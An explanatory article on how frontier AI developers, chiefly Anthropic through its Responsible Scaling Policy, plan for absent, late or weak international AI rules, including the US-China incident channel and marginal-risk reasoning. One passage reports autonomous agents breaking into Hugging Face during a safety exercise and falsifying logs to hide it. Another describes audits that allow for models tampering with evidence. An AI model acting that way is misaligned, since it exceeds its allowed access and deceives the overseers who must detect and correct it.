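# How AI developers plan for failure or weakness of international governance of AI

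## International rules for AI and the ways they can fall short

Frontier developers are the handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Executives at several of them have argued for years that the gravest risks, such as large cyberattacks, the loss of human control over AI and AI helping people build biological weapons, need rules that bind every developer in every country. No such rules exist as of late 2026. The companies have kept building AI, and each has had to decide, in published policy or through its conduct, what it will do if international rules never come, come late or are weak.

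### What governments and companies have agreed

Since 2023, governments have issued a series of declarations, negotiated one treaty, set up two United Nations bodies and opened a line of communication between the United States and China. Companies have also signed one set of promises.

| Instrument | Who takes on duties | What they undertake | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025, New Delhi 2026) | Signing governments, without legal force | Shared aims and further talks | Nobody |
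| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul, 2024) | Signing companies, without legal force | Publish a safety policy, set risk thresholds, hold back models that exceed them | Nobody with power to enforce |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States that ratify it | Keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A conference of member states, working from their own reports |
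| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | Nobody | A yearly report on the evidence and a yearly meeting | Nothing to check |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | The two governments, through parallel statements | Talk about risks and warn each other of incidents | Nobody |

The summits' widest agreement on the dangers of AI came at the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Six months later in Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work towards common thresholds for severe risk, but China did not sign. The countries never agreed on these thresholds. The statement that about sixty countries signed in Paris in February 2025 contained none, and the United States and Britain did not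 sign it. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 dealt more with access to AI and its economic benefits than with catastrophic risk.

The convention is the only treaty in the list. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. It takes effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them from Council members. The United States signed it under President Biden but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Each member state may apply the treaty's duties directly to private companies or pursue the same ends by other means. The treaty does not cover national defence or most research and development before release, and it sets no point at which a frontier developer must stop training.

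The UN General Assembly created a forty-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel may summarise evidence but not prescribe policy. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. By contrast, China's foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeated on 28 September that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

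### The Seoul commitments and frontier safety policies

Companies signed only one of these instruments, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The sixteen original signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, but not DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. A few other companies joined later.

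Each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its models before and during training and before release, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to publish its method in time for the Paris summit. In their strongest promise, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" where "mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Because this covers development as well as deployment, a company that continued training such a model would break the commitment even if it never released it.

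A company puts this into practice through a frontier safety policy, its published rules for judging and reducing catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic issued the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own before the Seoul summit opened. Under most of these policies, the company picks a dangerous ability, such as giving someone with basic scientific training real help towards a biological weapon, and describes a level of it, called a capability threshold, that would call for stronger protection. The company tests its models as it develops them. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place, such as filters that block dangerous requests and security good enough to keep thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. If the safeguards are not ready,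 the policy may require the company to hold the model back or stop training it.

Under the Seoul commitments, each AI company sets its own risk thresholds, runs the tests, judges the results and can amend its policy afterwards. It may invite outsiders to review its work, but they cannot overrule it.

Much also depends on what a company counts as risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a biological attack is 1 in 1,000 without AI, and that a freely available model raises it to 5 in 1,000. A second company wants to release an equally capable model. If it were the only such model, it would also add 4 in 1,000. This is its absolute risk, the total risk a company's models pose after accounting for its safeguards. But because the first model is already out and most people who want such help have it, the second release may raise the chance only from 5 to 5.2 in 1,000. The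 extra 0.2 in 1,000 is its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what other developers' models already impose.

The Seoul promise sets absolute thresholds, which concern the risks of a model or system and make no exception for what rivals have released. A marginal measure makes some sense, because withholding the second model in the example would prevent very little. But ten companies could each add a small amount of risk without crossing their own thresholds, while the total kept rising. A company that uses a marginal measure also has to know how dangerous its rivals' models are, when it is hard enough to establish this for its own.

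### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an understanding between those two governments could do more than a declaration with sixty signatures. Progress has been slow since officials from both countries met on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Xi Jinping and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, until Xi and Donald Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue. The first session took place in September as part of a round of trade talks, according to a Chinese commerce ministry announcement reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

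The incident channel followed within days, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews set the two governments' statements side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements are a few sentences long and nearly identical, and both include a channel for incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and called the subject Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026" and used the term AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, that the summit itself ended without a formal AI agreement.

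The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He did not promise any limit on what either country's companies may build.

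The alerts themselves require procedures and staff that the governments have yet to describe. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, described the steps in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Each country would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and find technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on incidents that seriously harm people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that the governments still had not publicly indicated who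 would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

It is unconfirmed whether the November dialogue took place. Trump and Xi spoke about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but that was a leaders' meeting, and five days later a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as set for November. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, reported that the two sides had formally confirmed the 27th, but UDN is the only source for that date.

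### No rules, late rules and weak rules

International governance can fail a developer that was counting on it in more than one way, and the difference matters for planning.

The most obvious failure is the absence of a rule. No international instrument restricts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then speed up the next round. Several developers regard it as among the most dangerous things they could do. No international instrument requires a company to seek permission before it trains a larger model, either. US policy makes this unlikely to change soon. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported Trump's declaration that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

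Governments can also agree on a rule only after the event it should have governed. In July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models, during what should have been a safety exercise, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo describes a similar case as a likely trigger for a US-China alert, in which an agent gains unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Washington and Beijing agreed to create the channel for such alerts about two months after the break-in. It is impossible to say whether the break-in would have called for a warning to Beijing, because the governments have not announced a threshold.

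The most common problem is weak rules. Some are weak because they are voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, which a company can break at the risk of only embarrassment. Others lack any means of verification. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no written statement from the talks that included the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide which operations count as major. In the Chinese account of the meeting, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued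 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

International rules can also leave out an important country. The United States did not sign the Paris statement, and China has not signed the Council of Europe convention. Even if the signatories act carefully, their developers must still account for rivals in countries that have not signed.

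A company can say in advance what it will do if there is no treaty by a certain date. Weak rules are harder to plan for because there is no moment when they visibly fail, and the danger may remain even if every signatory complies. Weak rules may also be the only ones available for some time. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the rules on remote access to advanced chips over Chinese objections. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved when the leaders parted.

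### Why caution is costly for one company alone

Without a common rule, developers face what economists call a collective action problem, because each bears the losses from its own caution while the safety gained depends on all of them. In a simple example, five developers each decide whether to delay a model for more safety work. A company that delays loses 10 units in sales and competitive position, but the added safety is worth 4 units to each of the five. A company that delays alone therefore ends up 6 units worse off. If all five delay, each loses 10 and gains 20, so everyone is 10 units better off. But whatever the other four do, each company does better by 6 units if it doesn't delay. A binding rule removes that incentive because no company can then profit from the others' restraint.

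Real cases differ from this arithmetic in both directions. If a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe, delays by four out of five developers may add almost no safety, and a delay by only one adds even less. But caution can attract customers, staff and political goodwill, and a company with a long lead can wait without falling behind. A developer's policy therefore depends a good deal on how much it believes it would lose by stopping and how much it thinks the world would gain. Governments face the same problem. McGuire thinks China is still close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes restraint harder to negotiate.

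Developers have responded in four ways, and most combine several of them. Some include competitor-contingent commitments in their safety policies. Unlike unilateral commitments, these apply only if rivals are behind or are taking comparable precautions. Some measure a model's risk against rivals' models, so a model that would be unacceptable by itself becomes acceptable once others have released something similar. Some look for substitutes for international rules in American and EU law or in voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord of September 2026. The accord's signatories have until 31 December to engage an outside auditor, according to Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul*. Some have paused training or held back a finished model on their own, when no law or treaty required it.

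## Anthropic: commitments that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic has published the fullest plan of any frontier developer for what it will do if its rivals do not take the same precautions. The plan is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which has had nine versions since September 2023. In the first four, Anthropic committed unilaterally to hold models back if safeguards fell behind. In the five versions issued in 2026, whether it must delay a model depends on what it knows about its competitors.

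### The promise in versions 1 and 2

Anthropic originally promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last of the early versions, opens by summarizing that commitment.

The promise relied on AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models grew more dangerous. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic undertook to pause development and deployment if it could not have the next level's safeguards ready in time. Suppose a new model could help a science student build a biological weapon, and Anthropic's filters for such requests were three months from completion. The company would have had to wait three months, even if two rivals were already selling an equally capable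 model without filters, because it had promised to limit its absolute risk.

Both early versions had an exception for reckless rivals. In version 1, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and then only in consultation with governments. A footnote in version 2 broadened the exception. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards because doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

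The policy therefore included marginal risk well before 2026. But under version 2 the promise applied by default, and Anthropic would have had to invoke the exception and defend it.

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding the promise hard to apply. One of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February the company announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but acknowledged that it was becoming harder to be confident of this and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

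### Version 3.0 and its revisions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February without the unconditional promise. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful companies paused while careless ones carried on. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

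The new policy separates the measures Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote of the industry measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It thinks the best way to implement them would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers. They would decide which companies must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case was good enough. If countries regulate separately, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards to avoid a race to the bottom. It suggests that, until then, auditors and standards bodies could do some of this work by voluntary agreement.

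Anthropic also stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need. It said instead that a developer should make a "strong argument" that it has the danger under control. The company considered lists too rigid for a technology whose risks it could not yet describe in detail. But it is harder for an outsider to judge the strength of an argument than to check a list item by item, and Anthropic conceded that two companies might have very different ideas of a good argument.

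Four revisions followed within five months, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records them:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) clarified the threshold for automated AI research and made it explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not oblige it to.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) gave new powers to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the company's directors. The Trust can now request outside reviews of the company's risk assessments and must approve the reviewers.
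- Version 3.3 (26 May) rewrote the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had asked whether a model could significantly help a team towards a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The new test is whether the model could stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose expertise such a project needs, for a weapon comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) changed the threshold for automated AI research again and adjusted the rules on what Anthropic's risk assessments cover and who may read them in full.

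Anthropic's board approves such changes after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning.

### Company plans beside industry recommendations

The core of the policy is a table covering four dangers: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Misaligned systems are ones that pursue goals their developers did not intend. For each danger, the table gives a capability threshold, Anthropic's own plans, and its recommendations for every frontier developer.

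The row on automated research matters most for Anthropic's commitments about competitors. It covers AI that could replace large teams of top researchers, or greatly speed up their work, in fields where fast progress might upset international security. Anthropic's examples include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now the company tests only for the ability to do AI research.

| Danger | What Anthropic plans to do | What Anthropic recommends for every frontier developer |
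|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who misuse the model or steal its weights | Fund and complete ambitious "moonshot" security research; build an internal team that finds more ways round its filters than the participants in its bug bounty programmes do together | Make a strong argument that no user or team, even one with a leading state behind it, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
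| Insiders | Log all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems | Make a strong argument that even employees with the highest access, including the chief executive, could not use the models to cause a catastrophe |
| The models themselves | Examine the models' behaviour systematically, partly by studying their internal workings and by setting adversarial tests for its own auditing methods | Make a strong argument that the models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe, allowing for the possibility that they have tampered with the evidence |
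| Errors in the company's own judgement | Publish the results and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them | Apply very high standards of evidence, since AI may have done much of the analysis |

Anthropic's own plans are mostly tasks, while its recommendations describe a level of safety, so the company could finish every task and still be unable to make the arguments it recommends. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it declared one task complete on 6 October, almost three months early. For this task, it built an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters and compared the results with those of bug bounties run between April and September 2026. This is useful progress, but outperforming a few hundred bounty hunters doesn't show that the filters would stop a state from getting round them.

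The gap between Anthropic's plans and its recommendations varies from row to row. For known kinds of weapons and for misaligned systems, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendations continuously but does not guarantee this. For new kinds of weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses. It recommends that the industry go further, probably to the fourth of five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Its commitments are weakest for automated research, which involves the models it considers most dangerous. There it expects to lead the industry but makes no promise about how safe its models will be.

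How much security a developer needs also depends on international rules. Anthropic recommends defences against the strongest plausible attackers that are not part of a credible industry safety regime, so companies inside such a regime would not need to guard against theft by one another. If countries enforced a regime that covered American and Chinese developers, each developer would have fewer attackers to defend against. Without such a regime, the recommended standard is harder to reach, and Anthropic has not promised to reach it.

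Anthropic sets out its detailed goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and calls them public goals rather than hard commitments. It promises to report openly on its progress and to try not to weaken goals simply because it cannot meet them.

### What counts as "highly capable"

Anthropic's strongest promises about competitors apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, models can cross this threshold in two ways, the simpler of which is to become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

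The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress.

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective. Together these equal a ninefold increase in computing power. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate of progress has doubled if developers achieve that gain in one year. Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's productivity, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for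 computing power.

The definition has changed twice since February. Under version 3.0, a model met it if the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 ruled out that reading.

Version 3.4 dealt with a more difficult case, in which AI doubles the rate of progress compared with what would have happened otherwise, but progress is no faster than before. For example, AI capabilities might have risen by 10 points a year on some index and would now rise by only 5 without AI tools, but the tools keep the rate at 10. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because such a trend might continue at the same pace. The rate must now be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at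 least three generations of models. The company wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which it acknowledged had been hard to define.

Anthropic ties "highly capable" to AI research, which leaves out other dangers. A model might be able to replace a world-leading weapons specialist without speeding up AI research much. Anthropic would have to apply the protections it plans for such a model, but its promises to delay highly capable models would not cover it.

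### The three scenarios

Those promises are in Appendix A of the policy, which describes three situations involving competitors.

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, along the lines of its industry recommendations | Yes, until it can make the argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
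| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

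Suppose, for example, that Anthropic has just finished training a model that could replace the company's researchers at a reasonable cost, which makes it highly capable. Anthropic's security staff cannot yet make a strong argument that a hostile state would fail to steal the model's weights, and they need five months to fix the problem.

If the nearest rival is clearly a year behind, Anthropic is in the lead and must delay development and deployment as needed while its staff do the security work. But if a rival makes a breakthrough in the third month and is about to finish a similar model, Anthropic may stop believing that it has a significant lead. Its duty to delay would then lapse with two months of that work left.

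Now suppose that two rivals already have equally capable models, and both have shown convincingly that they can withstand state hackers. Anthropic has no lead, but all its relevant competitors are careful, so it must wait until its precautions are as good as theirs, even if that takes five months. Here the delay does not depend on Anthropic being ahead and may leave it further behind.

In the last case, Anthropic has the same two careful rivals and a third competitor with an equally capable model and poor security. Anthropic is not in the lead, and it cannot claim that all its competitors have strong safety measures. The appendix therefore requires no delay, even though Anthropic's model is as easy to steal as before and two of its three rivals have strong safety measures. Anthropic might still have to copy a good safeguard from one of the careful companies, but it need not hold its model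 back while it does so.

Anthropic needs strong evidence that every relevant competitor is careful, and a company that publishes nothing about its security provides none. A Chinese developer with excellent but secret precautions could therefore have the same effect on Anthropic's obligations as a reckless one. An international agreement that let inspectors confirm such precautions could provide the evidence, and so could a credible system of independent audits. Without either, Anthropic will often be unable to show that the conditions for a mandatory delay hold.

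Anthropic may still decide to pause. Since version 3.1 it has stated that it can do so in circumstances that the appendix does not cover, and in version 3.4 it wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. In November 2026 it delayed its next major training run by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. But Anthropic has not promised to pause in circumstances outside the appendix, so outsiders cannot hold it to doing so.

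Anthropic's other promises would still apply to the hypothetical model. Anthropic would have to carry out its plans for automated research, including the security projects, and explain publicly why it thought going ahead was justified. The Seoul commitments would also apply, whatever its rivals did.

### Risk Reports and marginal risk

That explanation goes in a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers Anthropic's released models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. For each danger, Anthropic must estimate the absolute risk, state whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds, and discuss whether it meets its own recommendations for the industry. It must then explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

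A report may also take the marginal risk into account. If Anthropic considers the risk from the whole industry's models high and relies partly on its own small marginal risk to justify continuing, the report must cover four more subjects:

- what Anthropic knows about its competitors' present and future capabilities and safeguards
- how much these comparisons influenced its assessment
- the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or developing more advanced ones, including for safety research and policy
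- what it has done to warn the public and encourage governments to regulate

Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. This makes it harder for the company to present a dangerous model as safe just because others are equally dangerous. Its duty to report on its own advocacy resembles the one in the version 2 footnote but applies in more situations.

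The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on a Risk Report and any plans that depend on it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But if marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report.

Anthropic must provide the extra analysis when it relies even partly on marginal risk, but it needs the extra approval only when that argument plays a major role. If the executives decided that a model's benefits would justify its release anyway, and that the comparison with rivals only strengthened the case, they would have to publish the comparison but could approve the report themselves.

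Little suggests that Anthropic needed this procedure for its second report, published in August 2026. On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from claims about its own models, such as that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. On automated research, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. A company that considers its absolute risk low does not need to argue that its rivals' models are just as dangerous. However, these arguments don't show how Anthropic weighed the risk from biological weapons, and a future report on more capable models may have to rely on marginal risk.

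Outside review is compulsory only in some cases. Anthropic must commission a review if a report covers highly capable models and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The Trust can also demand a review. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They may publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information, but they cannot stop a release. A separate yearly third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

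### Who decides whether the conditions apply

Appendix A does not specify how many months make a lead "significant", how close a rival must be to developing a model for that to count as "soon", or what would count as clear or strong evidence. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgement calls on what the policy means, and the officer and the chief executive decide whether to go ahead. Both would be judging conditions that determine whether their own company must accept a costly delay.

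Anthropic anticipated some of this criticism. It calls the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. It also hopes that companies will make their precautions easier for others to verify, so that each can be more careful. Its uncertainty is a fair reply to anyone who wanted exact figures, since a lead of three months might be long enough to fix one problem and far too short for another, but it does not explain why Anthropic alone should make that judgement.

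It has already proved difficult to judge whether Anthropic has crossed the automated research threshold. In August, Anthropic estimated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to the private version of the report, thought that the public version understated the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article on the threshold (Zinner, 2026), reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

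METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November, after examining internal data and interviewing Anthropic's staff. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the study's central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with considerable uncertainty. The range is too wide to show whether Anthropic is above or below a threshold of two times. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, nevertheless concluded from the study and the policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold.

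Anthropic reached its own decision within days. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and on 2 November it had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had met it. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November it had published a safety assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think this model had met the threshold, though it called that judgement uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research.

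They are harder to reconcile with Appendix A, whose duties concern a highly capable model that Anthropic has or "will imminently develop". The company told investors that it had met the threshold and was still evaluating the implications, but it did not name the future models it had in mind or say when it expected them. It is therefore unclear whether it believes the first two scenarios could already apply. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, had promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against the policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

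Outsiders cannot fully check the decision either. The evaluator METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes forecasts for future models, on which Anthropic had based its decision. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

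These disputes concerned Anthropic's own models, for which it had all the available data. To apply the first two scenarios, Anthropic would also have to judge what its competitors have built or will soon build, including unreleased models. Those competitors have the same commercial reasons for secrecy. METR needed months of work and unusual access to estimate the pace of research at Anthropic, which had invited it in, and still could not be sure whether the company had crossed the threshold. Anthropic is unlikely to have comparable evidence about every rival unless an outside body gathers it.

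## The argument that one company's pause would leave the world less safe

Anthropic cites safety as well as cost in defending commitments that depend on what its competitors do. It argues that a lone pause could make a catastrophe more likely, in which case its old promise to pause might have harmed the people it wanted to protect. Even if that argument is wrong, it gives Anthropic a respectable reason to do what its commercial interests already favoured.

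### The four steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what all frontier developers do, so society should care about the total risk rather than one company's share of it.
2. A company that stops alone loses influence over the industry and the means to do safety research on the most capable models.
3. The least careful developers then set the pace.
4. A pause by one careful company can therefore raise the total risk.

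In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic warned that if one company paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic kept the passage in a later revision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, who told TIME that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

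Few people dispute that the total risk depends on every developer. A long pause could limit a company's safety research, because some dangers may appear only in very advanced models, and a company whose best model was two years old could not study them. A short pause can free staff to do more safety research. Anthropic used its six-week training delay in November 2026 to move technical staff to safety and security work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

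Influence over other companies is harder to measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company gets others to copy its good practices. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. A company that stopped building new models would probably attract fewer recruits. But Amodei says the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, so falling behind would not end Anthropic's influence at once.

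The claim about careless developers depends on whether Anthropic has been restraining its rivals, by competing with them on safety or by lobbying for rules that bind them. If so, a long pause would weaken that restraint. Otherwise, the careless developers were already going as fast as they could, so a pause would not speed them up.

### Karnofsky's case against promising to pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, explained his reasons in a personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), published the day Anthropic released the policy. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he writes that a large voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He wanted the policies to push companies to work urgently on safeguards and to give regulators practices they could later make compulsory.

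The pause Karnofsky argues against might last for years. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would cross thresholds for which the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. RAND had concluded that no company could yet reach the highest of its five security levels.

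Even a pause of several years might be worthwhile if it persuaded other companies and governments to act. Karnofsky doubted that it would, because a company may be in a "grey zone" where it can neither show that a risk is low nor convince others that it is high. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025. It could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it introduced stronger protections, chiefly against misuse for chemical and biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused on entering the grey zone would have little evidence to show governments. Karnofsky expected that the company would look deluded and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

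He also thinks that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat another developer's pause as an opportunity. For this reason he does not regard the race as a coordination problem, although Anthropic cites a collective action problem in the policy itself. A voluntary agreement with good checks might be enough if every developer would rather slow down together, but only a law or some other form of compulsion will stop developers that would rather race.

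Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be the right choice in some future circumstances, depending on the evidence and the politics, and he has described some of them in a private document. He objects to promising a pause in advance because he has little confidence that he could define the right circumstances. This objection is narrower than the four-step argument and easier to defend, since it allows that a pause might do a lot of good. But outsiders can't hold Anthropic to the document as long as it stays private.

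### Thresholds that a company would rather not cross

Karnofsky had another reason for dropping the promise, which would apply even if a lone pause did no harm. Under the old policy, Anthropic's staff knew the company might have to stop if they announced that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards would be ready in time, though he does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions.

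This pressure can distort a company's judgment even if nobody lies. Suppose that, after a test, staff think the model is equally likely to have crossed a threshold or not. They can say so if the announcement would have little effect on the company. But if it would halt training for a year, they have a strong incentive to recheck every assumption that suggests the model is dangerous, and much less incentive to question the reassuring ones.

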